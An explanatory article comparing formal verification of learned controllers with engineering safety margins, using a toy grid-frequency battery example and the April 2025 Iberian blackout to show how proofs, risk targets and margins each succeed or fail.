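# Formal Verification and Engineering Safety Margins for AI-Controlled Physical Systems

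## What do computer scientists and engineers each mean by "safe"?

Automatic controllers run much of the infrastructure people depend on. In a power grid, a reactor or a pumping station, a controller reads sensors, compares the readings with a target and adjusts a valve, a motor or a battery. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, whether it is a whole grid or a single pump. Traditionally, they wrote the control rules by hand. A learned controller is a control rule, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data.

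Before a learned controller runs a plant, someone has to show that it will not do unacceptable harm. Computer science and engineering have different methods for showing this. Computer scientists use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that every behaviour in a description of the system meets a stated requirement. Safety engineers, who work on bridges, aircraft and reactors, estimate the danger, reduce it to a level that society accepts, and leave a margin for whatever the estimate missed.

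Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, wrote *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (2025) after a ten-hour power failure in Spain and Portugal that caused at least eight deaths. He thinks AI could help to prevent such events, but that "probably safe" isn't good enough for a grid. He wants a proof that the controller will keep quantities such as voltage within set bounds under all possible operating conditions. By contrast, the US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) calls the idea that a system is either safe or unsafe a common misconception, and adds that "there is no perfect safety".

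Read literally, these positions contradict each other. Some of the conflict, though, comes from the word "safe", which the two fields define differently.

### Safety as tolerable risk

Engineers' definitions largely follow ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given context, based on its current values. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a rare reactor meltdown can be compared with frequent minor car crashes. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

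Under this definition, an unchanged machine can stop being safe because the tolerable level of risk varies with use and over time. The National Academies note that the same aircraft has one tolerable risk in commercial service and another in military service, and that the Wright brothers accepted dangers no airline passenger would accept now. ISO/IEC recommend reviewing the tolerable level whenever new technology makes an improvement affordable. They also caution against the adjective "safe" because the public takes it to mean protected from all hazards, so their guide recommends "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

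The standard is still strict. The National Academies quote a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights on commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, a person who took one flight a day would expect to fly for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

A safety margin is the distance between expected operation and the point of failure. If a beam breaks at 20 tonnes and the heaviest expected load is 10, the margin is 10 tonnes. Engineers keep a margin because loads, materials and estimates can all turn out worse than expected, and they calculate its size separately. Grid operators keep margins too. Dalrymple describes their "spinning reserves", power plants that run at part load so they can make up a sudden shortfall at once.

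### Safety as something that never happens

Computer scientists also use "safety" in a technical sense that involves neither harm nor probability. Leslie Lamport introduced this sense in his 1977 paper *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something bad never happens, for instance that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. Lamport paired it with liveness, the property that something good eventually happens. A train that never leaves the depot satisfies every safety property about collisions but fails the liveness property that it eventually arrives.

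Proving a safety property requires a model and a specification. The model describes the plant and the disturbances that can act on it in mathematical terms. The specification defines precisely which behaviours are acceptable. A proof shows that every behaviour the model allows meets the specification, and a computer can often check it step by step.

Formal verification is strong because a proof covers every behaviour the model allows, while tests cover only a sample. In Dalrymple's example of what tests can miss, a transformer overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cuts the output of renewable sources. Engineers may have tested each event separately but never both together. A proof covers the combination, provided that the model includes it.

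Dalrymple accepts that his guarantee holds only while the real setting stays consistent with the mathematical model, and he wants operators to monitor for that continuously. The specification can also be wrong. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, retells a case that Nancy Leveson described forty years ago. A computer that controlled a chemical reactor was required to leave all "controlled variables" as they were if a fault occurred. The system engineers meant process variables such as temperature and pressure, but the programmers took the phrase to mean software values such as the setting of the catalyst valve. When a fault occurred just after the computer had opened that valve, the computer left its setting unchanged and the reactor overheated. A proof that the program met the requirement as the programmers understood it would have succeeded.

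Safety engineers therefore distinguish verification, which includes formal proof, from validation. Verification, as the National Academies use the term, means checking whether the team built the system correctly, and validation means checking whether it built the right system.

### Wear, bugs and attackers

The two definitions suit different kinds of failure. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Failures and Failure Classification* explains how IEC 61508, the general international standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software, distinguishes random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure results from physical degradation and happens at an unpredictable time. A systematic failure follows deterministically from a cause such as a design mistake, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes it. The fault may go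 undiscovered for years, but the system fails every time the fault's trigger occurs. The ILO Encyclopaedia, a reference work on occupational safety, lists triggers such as a particular combination of inputs, an environmental condition and an incorrect sensor reading.

Engineers who work with steel, concrete and transformers deal with a lot of random failure, because materials vary from batch to batch, loads vary from day to day, and parts wear out. Probability is the natural way to describe these failures, since engineers can estimate a failure rate from the records of thousands of similar parts.

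Software developers have far fewer random failures to count, because software does not fatigue, wear out or burn out (Schneidewind, 2004). Its failures are systematic, meaning that the same input produces the same bad output. The same is true of a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training. Duplication also helps less with software. A spare pump protects against a worn bearing, but a second copy of a faulty program fails on the same input as the first.

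An attacker can search for a dangerous input that might occur by chance only once in a million years, and supply it tomorrow. The National Academies show an image-recognition network that labels a school bus an ostrich after a change to the picture too small for a person to notice. The average frequency of bad inputs offers little assurance against an attacker, so requiring that a system never fail begins to look reasonable.

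The distinction between random and systematic failures is not strict. Lundteigen and Rausand observe that if the trigger for a systematic failure arrives at random, one can argue that the failure occurs at random too. Suppose a controller fails only in a certain kind of heatwave, which occurs about once in twenty years. The failure then has a frequency even though nothing has worn out, but it may not be possible to know that frequency in advance.

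### Engineers who prove and computer scientists who estimate

Engineers tolerate some risk, but they also use formal methods from computer science. The National Academies list model checking, an automated search through all the states of a model, among the disciplines ordinarily used to develop safety-critical systems. Railway engineers have used proof on a large scale. For the driverless line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in 1998, Matra Transport developed the safety-critical software together with a mathematical proof that it met its specification. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a chapter for safety engineers, argues that these methods should interest them because statistical methods cannot assess the risk from software at anything like the level required for acceptably safe operation.

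The engineers' risk-based approach, which quantifies risk and reduces it until it is acceptable, was still new to this field when IEC 61508 appeared in the late 1990s, according to Ladkin (2011) in *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems*. Until then, engineers had usually tried to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong, which critics thought was an endless task. That older goal is much closer to Dalrymple's than to the committee's.

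Many computer scientists work with probabilities. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, starts from the view that the risk society will accept determines how safe a critical system has to be, and finds that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically for software is relatively modest. Shaw describes a "deep-seated urge" among software engineers to prove their programs correct, but says that in practice they mostly stop at a result good enough for the purpose. Engineers are also sometimes the ones who doubt a statistical method. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue against the claim that methods for predicting random hardware failure also work for software. They write that the claim had gone unchallenged in academic papers, while many practising engineers were suspicious of it.

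Even Dalrymple is less absolute than his slogan. He names nuclear power as one of his models for AI on the grid, and the requirement there is often a chance of dangerous failure below 1 in 10,000 per year. A reactor that meets this requirement is "probably safe", in the sense that its calculated risk is below a set limit.

The standards contain a similar mixture. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry in the international electrotechnical vocabulary for batteries and other stores of electrical energy, defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk and leaves the threshold to be settled case by case. A note adds that the system is in a safe state only if no conditions that might lead to intolerable risk can occur. Whether such conditions can occur is the kind of yes-or-no question that a proof about a good model could answer.

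The dispute therefore comes down to whether anyone can justify a very small failure probability for a piece of software, and how much a proof about a model is worth when nobody can. Dobbe, who writes from the field of system safety, holds that technical choices about the model or algorithm cannot safeguard an AI system by themselves, and that hazard analysis has to run from end to end and include the context of use. Neither a proof about a network nor a failure rate for one meets that standard.

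### Average accuracy, a third habit

Machine-learning researchers, who supply the learned controllers, have mostly aimed instead for good average performance. The National Academies note that learning algorithms traditionally minimise the average error over the training data, which can improve performance on common cases while worsening it on rare ones. Evaluations also usually focus on accuracy at the specific task.

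*Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes two members of the committee on how the fields differ. Thomas Dietterich contrasts the average-case accuracy of machine learning with the worst-case accuracy that safety-critical work requires. George Pappas, the chair, says that safety engineers restrict the domain in which a system may run so that it performs safely there, whereas machine-learning researchers want a model that generalises across all environments.

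The committee illustrates the gap by comparing two figures. The best image classifier it cites gets 97.0 percent of answers right on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, while a common baseline for safety-critical systems is an error rate of one in a billion. A controller that acts once a second makes 86,400 decisions a day. If 3 percent of them were wrong, it would make 2,592 errors a day, compared with one in about 32 years at the one-in-a-billion rate. The comparison is rough, because a misread photograph may not hurt anyone and engineers usually state the one-in-a-billion rate as dangerous failures per hour of operation. But the gap is too wide for a more careful choice of units to close, and the committee does not expect existing machine-learning methods to close it alone. It looks to other parts of the system for help, such as radar that still works when the camera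 fails.

A conventional component comes with a written statement of what it should do. The National Academies observe that the specification for a learned component is instead a set of training examples. No set of examples covers every input, so somebody has to write the missing statement before provers can show that the component meets it or risk assessors can measure failures against it.

### A battery that holds grid frequency

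We can apply these ideas numerically to a small example, a battery that helps control the frequency of a power grid. The grid's alternating current has a target frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe. The frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. The battery can raise the frequency by discharging and lower it by charging.

Let x be the deviation from the target in Hz. Once a second the controller reads x and chooses a correction u, after which the deviation becomes

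x_next = 0.9x + u + w.

The factor 0.9 means that a deviation shrinks by a tenth each second on its own. The correction u is the change in frequency that the battery causes. The disturbance w is everything else, such as customers switching on kettles or clouds covering solar panels, and is assumed never to exceed 0.1 in either direction. The specification is that |x|, the size of the deviation, stays at or below 0.5.

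The learned controller is a network of two neurons, each of which passes on a positive input and turns a negative one into zero. One neuron receives x and the other receives −x. The output u is −0.5 times the first neuron's result plus 0.5 times the second's, which equals −0.5x for any x. If the deviation is 0.4 and the disturbance is 0.1, the battery supplies −0.2 and the next deviation is 0.36 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.26. Without the battery, the next deviation would be 0.46, and another disturbance of 0.1 would take it to 0.514, past the limit.

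This is an illustration, not a grid model. The equation omits delays, the battery's remaining charge and the inertia of many spinning machines, all of which affect real grid frequency. The weights are also tidier than training would produce.

A computer scientist who wants a proof asks whether |x| can ever exceed 0.5 if it starts within the limit and no disturbance exceeds 0.1. A safety engineer wants to know how often the real disturbance exceeds 0.1 and by how much, what damage a breach would cause, and how far below 0.5 the battery should normally keep |x|. A traditional machine-learning researcher measures the average deviation over recorded days.

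That average can hide a serious flaw. Suppose a larger network behaves the same way except in a narrow band around x = 0.45, where training has left it with the wrong sign, so that u = +0.5x. From 0.45, the next deviation is 0.63 + w, which is at least 0.53 even with the most helpful disturbance, so the deviation exceeds the limit within a second. On ordinary days the battery keeps the deviation far below 0.45, so the recordings contain almost no such moments. The average therefore barely changes, even though the network fails when the battery is most needed.

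## How do engineers set a safety margin, and when does it fail?

The simplest way to set a margin is with a safety factor, which is strength divided by load. For the earlier beam, which breaks at 20 tonnes and carries at most 10, the factor is 2. For a long time engineers chose these factors from experience, raising them after a collapse and cautiously lowering them when structures of one type had stood for decades without trouble. A safety factor is easy to check, but engineers can't calculate from it alone how likely the beam is to fail.

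### Equal factors, unequal risks

Structural engineers treat a beam's strength R and the load S on it as random quantities, because materials and loads both vary. The beam fails if R is below S.

Take two designs that both have a mean strength of 150 and a mean load of 90, in the same units. Both have a safety factor of 150/90, or 1.67. In the steadier design, strength has a standard deviation of 15 and load has one of 12. In the more variable design, the standard deviations are 25 and 20. Engineers compare such designs with the reliability index:

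β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The numerator is the average gap between strength and load. The denominator is the standard deviation of that gap, because the variances of independent quantities add. So β is the number of standard deviations between the average gap and zero, where failure begins.

For the steadier design, β = 60/√(225 + 144) ≈ 3.1. For the more variable one, β = 60/√(625 + 400) ≈ 1.9. If strength and load are independent and normally distributed, the failure probabilities are about 0.0009 and 0.03. The more variable design is therefore over thirty times as likely to fail, even though both have the same safety factor.

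Both assumptions matter. A heatwave reduces the current a transformer can carry and raises demand for air conditioning, so strength falls as load rises. If the two had a correlation of −0.5 in the steadier design, β would fall to about 2.6 and the failure probability would rise to about 0.005, nearly six times the original figure. The choice of distribution matters most for very rare failures. Two curves can fit the same hundred measurements equally well but give failure probabilities that differ many times over around one in a million, where there are no measurements.

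Most designers use partial factors instead of calculating β. These factors split the overall margin between the separate sources of uncertainty. Designers start with a cautiously low strength, usually one that 95 percent of specimens exceed, and a cautiously high load. They then divide the strength by one factor, multiply the load by another, and check that the reduced strength is enough to carry the increased load. Under the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, typical factors are 1.35 for permanent loads such as the weight of a floor, 1.5 for variable loads such as snow, and 1.5 for the strength of concrete.

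This procedure shows a difference between the two designs that the single factor of 1.67 did not. In the steadier design, 95 percent of beams are stronger than 125, and 95 percent of loads are below 110. In the more variable design, those figures are 109 and 123, so the cautious strength is below the cautious load before the designer applies any partial factor.

Code committees choose partial factors so that typical designs reach a target β. The Eurocode target for an ordinary building is 3.8 over fifty years, a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. For an ordinary building, the American standard ASCE 7 sets a target of 3.0 if the failure would be gradual and local, and 4.0 if it would be sudden and widespread. Neither example design reaches 3.8. If the scatter stayed the same, the steadier one would need a mean strength of 163, 9 percent more than it has, and the more variable one would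 need 212, or 41 percent more, so better knowledge of the loads and materials saves steel.

These probabilities leave out blunders such as a misread drawing or a forgotten bolt, which cause many real collapses. Codes deal with blunders through independent checks and site inspections, because a larger partial factor helps only if the blunder is small.

### Combining parts into a plant

A reactor or a chemical plant has thousands of parts, and many of them can fail without hurting anyone. Engineers draw a fault tree to find the combinations of failures that matter. They begin with the event they want to avoid and work backwards through its possible causes. If any one of several causes is enough, they join the causes with an OR gate and, for rare events, add the probabilities. If several things must go wrong together, they use an AND gate and multiply the probabilities.

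Suppose the frequency example has two batteries, either of which can hold the frequency alone. About once a year, a disturbance occurs that would break the 0.5 Hz limit if neither battery responded. Each battery fails to respond to 1 call in 100, which is its probability of failure on demand (pfd). If the failures are independent, both batteries fail on 1 call in 10,000, so the limit is broken about once in 10,000 years, compared with about once in 100 years for a single battery.

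Redundancy rarely helps that much, because some causes disable both units at once. The batteries might share a cooling system, a maintenance crew or a faulty frequency sensor. Engineers call these common-cause failures and often model them as a fixed share of each unit's failures. If 5 percent of a battery's failures also disable the other one, the shared part of the pfd is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. The independent part is 0.0095 squared, about 0.00009. The total is 0.00059, or a breach about every 1,700 years. A third identical battery would barely lower the total, because the shared 0.0005 would remain.

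Designers reduce the shared part by using different manufacturers, separate rooms and separate power supplies. None of this helps if both batteries run the same faulty program.

### How small the risk has to be

A fault tree gives an estimated risk, and someone then has to decide whether it is low enough. IEC 61508 provides four safety integrity levels for this purpose. The National Academies give traffic lights at a junction as an example of level 1 and electronic flight controls as an example of level 4. Each level corresponds to a band of failure probabilities, expressed as the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown valve, and as dangerous failures per hour for equipment that works often or continuously.

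| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An engineer sets the required level by comparing the existing risk with the tolerable risk. If a tank would overflow dangerously once in five years without protection, and society tolerates one such overflow in 10,000 years, the protection may fail at most 1 in every 2,000 times it is needed, which falls within level 3. These bands apply to random hardware failures. For software, the standard prescribes development methods that become stricter with each level.

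Aviation regulators derived their best-known target from accident records. Large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of those. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they limited all the systems together to one such accident per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible failures that could destroy it and divided the limit among them, which allowed each a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. They also ruled that no single failure may be catastrophic, however low its estimated probability. In nuclear power, the US regulator uses limits of about 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and 1 in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity.

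British law adds a duty to keep reducing a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may refuse a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose 100 workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, and a guard would halve that risk. Over twenty years, the guard would prevent a tenth of a death on average. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard is worth £200,000. The company would have to buy it at £250,000 but could refuse at £5 million. As a rough guide, Britain's safety regulator treats a yearly risk of death as intolerable if it is above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public, and as broadly acceptable if it is below 1 in a million.

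### Margins on a power grid

Grid operators mostly plan with the N-1 criterion, which requires that a grid with N components in service can lose any one of them and still keep every flow and voltage within limits. The rule doesn't consider how likely each loss is. If two parallel lines can each carry 1,000 megawatts (MW), the operator may send only 1,000 MW through the pair, because either line might have to carry the whole flow. To check the rule, a computer calculates the flows and voltages that would follow each loss on a list of possible losses.

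The rule depends on a second failure being unlikely before the operator can restore the margin. If two particular lines fail independently, each once in ten years on average, they will fail within half an hour of each other about once in 900,000 years. But failures on a grid are often linked, because the power from a lost line moves to neighbouring lines. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) describes how an overloaded line disconnected and the two remaining connections to the area then tripped. Automatically disconnecting customers couldn't balance generation and demand inside the isolated area, which lost power.

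Operators size the reserve the same way. In continental Europe, they jointly keep 3,000 MW ready to respond within 30 seconds, enough to cover the loss of roughly two of the largest nuclear units. A plant that provides this reserve can't sell all of its output. If keeping one megawatt ready for an hour cost an illustrative €10, the 3,000 MW would cost about €263 million a year. The N-1 rule can also leave half the capacity of a pair of lines unused on an ordinary day.

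### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to find out why. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) attributes the collapse to a combination of factors that drove the voltage too high.

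Frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, but voltage varies from place to place. It depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing lasting work. Bialek (2026) explains in *Iberian blackout* that equipment raises the voltage nearby when it produces reactive power and lowers it when it absorbs reactive power. Transmission lines absorb reactive power when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltages tend to rise when lines carry less power.

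Conventional power stations can absorb more reactive power as the voltage rises. Spanish rules instead had most wind and solar plants absorb it in a fixed ratio to their output, so a plant that cut its output also absorbed less, even if the voltage was already too high. Portugal required its wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and Bialek notes that Portugal had no voltage problem of its own until the Spanish collapse brought its grid down.

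Bialek counts only ten conventional plants that provided continuous voltage control, mainly in the centre and north of Spain, while much of the solar generation was in the south-west. Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, reports that a unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. Another unit replaced it overnight, but after security assessments in the morning, the grid operator concluded that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day. According to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled that day was the lowest of 2025.

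The trouble began half an hour before the collapse with two oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the grid. Bialek traces one of them to faulty controls at a solar plant. To damp the oscillations, operators reconnected lines and reduced exports. They also switched off some shunt reactors, which are large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled voltages down. The oscillations stopped, but the lines now carried less power and produced more reactive power, and some of the reactors that could absorb it were off.

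Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the panel's findings, describes what happened next. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. In *The Iberian Blackout*, whose updated version draws on the final report, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that this reduced the plants' absorption of reactive power by about 100 megavars (Mvar), assuming a typical fixed ratio of reactive to real power. Small solar installations also began to disconnect. At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada tripped on its overvoltage protection, removing 355 MW of generation and 165 Mvar of absorption.

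The voltage rose further, and 19 seconds later plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW of generation. Another 928 MW disconnected within the next two seconds. By 12:33:19 the Spanish and Portuguese grids were losing synchronism with the rest of Europe, and five seconds later both grids had collapsed.

The three groups of trips and the losses just before them came to about 2,500 MW, less than the 3,000 MW that Europe holds in reserve. Extra reserve of that kind would have replaced the missing power but would not have absorbed the excess reactive power. According to the panel's simulations, more rotating machinery, which slows changes in frequency, wouldn't have saved the grid either, but a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

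Spain had some of that reserve but couldn't use it in time. According to ENTSO-E's figures, about 58 percent of the shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Staff had to connect the rest by hand, and Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

### Which rules held and which were broken

Two months after the blackout, Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, published its own account, *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), which finds that voltage and frequency were within their limits at 12:30. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports from the panel's findings that the grid had passed every N-1 calculation that morning. According to the section on incident criteria in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), neither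 the oscillations nor the fatal overvoltage in Spain counted as a violation. The overvoltage was high enough to count but too brief.

| Criterion | Requirement | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-1 security | No limit broken after any single loss | Met in the calculations | Digital Substation |
| Operating voltage | 375 to 435 kilovolts (kV) on the 400 kV grid | Met at 12:30 | REE |
| High-voltage incident | Above 1.1 times the nominal voltage for over 30 seconds | Not triggered, as it lasted 16 seconds | gruizlegal |
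| Reactive power from conventional plants | Match the reference value at least 75 percent of the time | Missed by several large generators | Power Magazine |
| Staying connected at high voltage | No disconnection below the prescribed voltage and duration | Missed in at least ten trips | Digital Substation |
| Automatic load shedding | Disconnect customers in steps as frequency falls | Met, but the collapse continued | Power Magazine |

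Spanish rules left a margin of only 5 kV, or zero, between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage above which generators could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

Yet the Granada transformer tripped when the main grid next to it was at only 417.9 kV, within even the stricter European range. The operator was watching that voltage, but the relay that disconnected the plant measured the voltage on the other side of the transformer, in the local network that collects power from several plants. REE infers that the transformer's setting, which fixes the ratio between the two voltages, still suited the low voltages of a few minutes earlier.

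REE and the power companies disagree about what went wrong. REE puts much of the blame on conventional generators that failed to absorb the reactive power they were required to absorb and on plants that disconnected too early. EPRI's review stresses the small number of voltage-controlling units and the more than one hundred manual switching actions that morning. It also places some of the morning's voltages in the emergency range, while REE considers them normal. ENTSO-E's panel, led by experts from Austria and Hungary, faulted the generators' performance, the protection settings and the manual reactors. Bialek reports that Spain's regulator opened proceedings against both REE and power companies in April 2026, so legal responsibility was still unsettled a year after the event.

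### When the danger is missing from the calculation

REE argues that the blackout exceeded what the grid was designed to survive. It lists the failures in order and counts up to N-12, while the standard requires N-1. If twelve independent failures each had a 1 in 100 chance of happening in the same few minutes, the probability of all twelve happening together would be 1 in 10²⁴, and nobody could reasonably plan for that.

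But the failures were not independent. According to REE's own account, each disconnection raised the voltage, which caused others. The chance of the twelfth failure given the first eleven may therefore have been close to one. The count also includes the oscillations and the generators' weak response to rising voltage, neither of which is the sudden loss of a component. So although N-12 fairly describes how much had gone wrong by the end, it is a poor measure of how unlikely those failures were.

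Albustami and Taha tested this link in simulations of standard model grids. In the worst event on each of three grids, 11, 4 and 17 plants tripped. When they removed the overvoltage relays from the model, only 3, 1 and 1 plants reached the voltage at which a relay would have acted. When they kept the relays but had the plants adjust their reactive power in response to the voltage, the trips fell to 2, 0 and 1. Each relay protects its own plant from damage, but together the relays spread the failure. Standard N-1 software doesn't include these relays. It calculates the steady voltages on the main grid after a loss, but doesn't check whether a relay inside a plant will act before the voltages settle.

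The same thing happened with the measures against oscillations, which worked but raised the voltage. Load shedding, which disconnects customers to stop the frequency from falling, also activated as designed, but it raised the voltage again because lines carry less power when they supply fewer customers. Each safeguard protected one quantity but worsened another that its designers had not included.

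A margin can still help against causes that nobody foresaw, as long as they act through the quantity that has the margin. A beam with twice the necessary strength will survive an unexpected crowd, an unusual snowfall or a careless crane driver. The margin won't necessarily help against a different kind of failure. The Tacoma Narrows bridge in Washington State could resist the steady push of a much stronger wind than the one that destroyed it in 1940. It fell because a wind of about 65 km/h made the deck twist in ever larger swings, which the designers had not considered.

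A calculated probability gives even less protection than a physical margin because it covers only the causes included in the calculation. In the frequency example with one battery, the deviation x follows x_next = 0.4x + w. Suppose an engineer drops the assumption that w never exceeds 0.1 and treats it as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, independent from one second to the next. The standard deviation of x is then about 0.055, so the limit of 0.5 is more than nine standard deviations away, and the expected time to a breach is several hundred billion years. But if a large power station fails once a year and pushes the frequency down by 0.6 Hz in a second, the deviation exceeds the limit about once a year, several hundred billion times as often as calculated.

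It is debatable whether engineers could have foreseen the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls it the first blackout in continental Europe to involve a cascade of generator disconnections along with rising voltage. *The overvoltage-driven blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on 28th April 2025* (Rouco Rodríguez, Echavarren Cerezo and Lobato Miguélez, 2026) notes that the scientific literature widely discusses the opposite problem, collapse from low voltage. But Power Magazine reports that the panel found root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe, and EPRI describes years of overvoltage in Spain that frequently caused disconnections. On the day of the blackout, two railway transformers tripped shortly after 11:00 as the voltage recovered, which REE calls a prelude to what came later. Three weeks after the Iberian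 blackout, according to ENTSO-E (2026), high voltage tripped every transformer between the two main voltage levels in North Macedonia and blacked out the country.

Albustami and Taha conclude that the exact path of the Iberian collapse would have been hard to predict but that its mechanism was visible beforehand. That seems right, although the evidence concerned a quantity that the main security calculation left out. José Luis Domínguez-García, who heads a power systems group at the Spanish research institute IREC, similarly called the grid reliable and safe "according to the parameters and models used" in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators confirms event was caused by multiple factors*.

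Once engineers know a mechanism, they can calculate a margin for it. Albustami and Taha built a method that predicts the voltage at each relay after a possible event, and compared its predictions with detailed simulations of 185 events on four model grids. It flagged all 55 dangerous events and raised five false alarms. No plant that it declared safe tripped within the one-second test window. But the method depends on accurate relay data. When they assumed that relay thresholds were uncertain by 1 percent of the nominal voltage, it could not declare any event safe on two of the grids, and it could declare only one safe on a third. In Spain, many actual relay settings did not match the rules, and operators had no live measurements from most small solar installations.

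## What does a formal proof about a learned controller establish?

A formal proof establishes that no behaviour the model allows can break the specification. In the frequency example, the network controlling the battery applies a correction of −0.5x, so the next deviation is 0.4x + w. If x is within ±0.5 and w is within ±0.1, the next deviation is at most 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.3 in size. This is below the limit of 0.5, so every permitted deviation leads to another permitted deviation for any disturbance within ±0.1.

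A deviation that starts within ±0.5 is still within ±0.5 a second later. The same argument applies to every second after that, so the deviation stays within ±0.5 forever. This reasoning is induction. The range ±0.5 is an invariant set, meaning a set of states that the system never leaves once inside.

Simulation can't replace this proof, because the proof covers every sequence of disturbances within ±0.1 and a simulated year of about 31.5 million seconds tests only one. Even an attacker who chose each disturbance within that range couldn't push the frequency past the limit. The proof doesn't cover the loss of a power station that lowers the frequency by 0.6 Hz, because the model excludes disturbances that large.

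The argument also relied on someone noticing that the two neurons together compute −0.5x. Nobody can simplify a network of thousands of neurons by hand, so a program called a verifier has to work from the weights.

### Bounding what a network can do

The simplest automatic method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest values each quantity can take. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, each neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.5, and the correction u lies between −0.25 and 0.25. The term 0.9x lies between −0.45 and 0.45. Adding the extremes gives 0.45 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.8, so the next deviation is within ±0.8. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the deviation stays within ±0.5.

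The bound is loose because it combines the largest deviation with a correction the battery makes only for the opposite deviation. At x = 0.5, the correction is −0.25, not +0.25. Splitting the range into smaller pieces removes some of these impossible combinations. The table shows the positive half of the range, and the negative half mirrors it.

| Range of x | Range of u | Bounds on the next deviation | Within ±0.5? |
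|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 to 0.5 (whole range) | −0.25 to 0.25 | −0.8 to 0.8 | No |
| 0 to 0.5 (two pieces) | −0.25 to 0 | −0.35 to 0.55 | No |
| 0 to 0.25 (four pieces) | −0.125 to 0 | −0.225 to 0.325 | Yes |
| 0.25 to 0.5 (four pieces) | −0.25 to −0.125 | −0.125 to 0.425 | Yes |

With four pieces, the proof succeeds. In this procedure, called branch and bound, the verifier bounds each piece, sets aside the pieces it has proved and splits the others again. If a piece contains a real violation, splitting cannot prove it safe, so verifiers also search for individual inputs that break the limit. In the flawed network from the first section, a verifier could report x = 0.45 as a counterexample, even though the recorded days contain almost no such moments.

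Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called CROWN, which replaces each neuron's bent response with one straight line above it and another below it. It then carries these lines through the network as formulas in x. Because x stays in the formulas, the deviation and the correction can partly cancel, which interval arithmetic doesn't allow.

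In the battery example, the second neuron's output never exceeds 0.25 − 0.5x. The line below the first neuron can have any slope between 0 and 1. A slope of 0 gives an upper bound of 0.55 on the next deviation, and a slope of 0.5 gives 0.425. A slope of 1 gives the exact answer, 0.3, without any splitting. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically.

### Exact answers and their cost

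A verifier can also describe the network exactly. Neurons like the two in the example are called rectified linear units (ReLUs). For a neuron with input z between −0.5 and 0.5 and output a, the exact description uses a switch s that must be 0 or 1:

a ≥ 0,  a ≥ z,  a ≤ 0.5s,  a ≤ z + 0.5(1 − s)

These inequalities force a to equal z when s is 1 and to be zero when s is 0. An integer-programming solver can then find the largest next deviation that satisfies the inequalities for both neurons. That deviation is 0.3, at x = 0.5 and w = 0.1.

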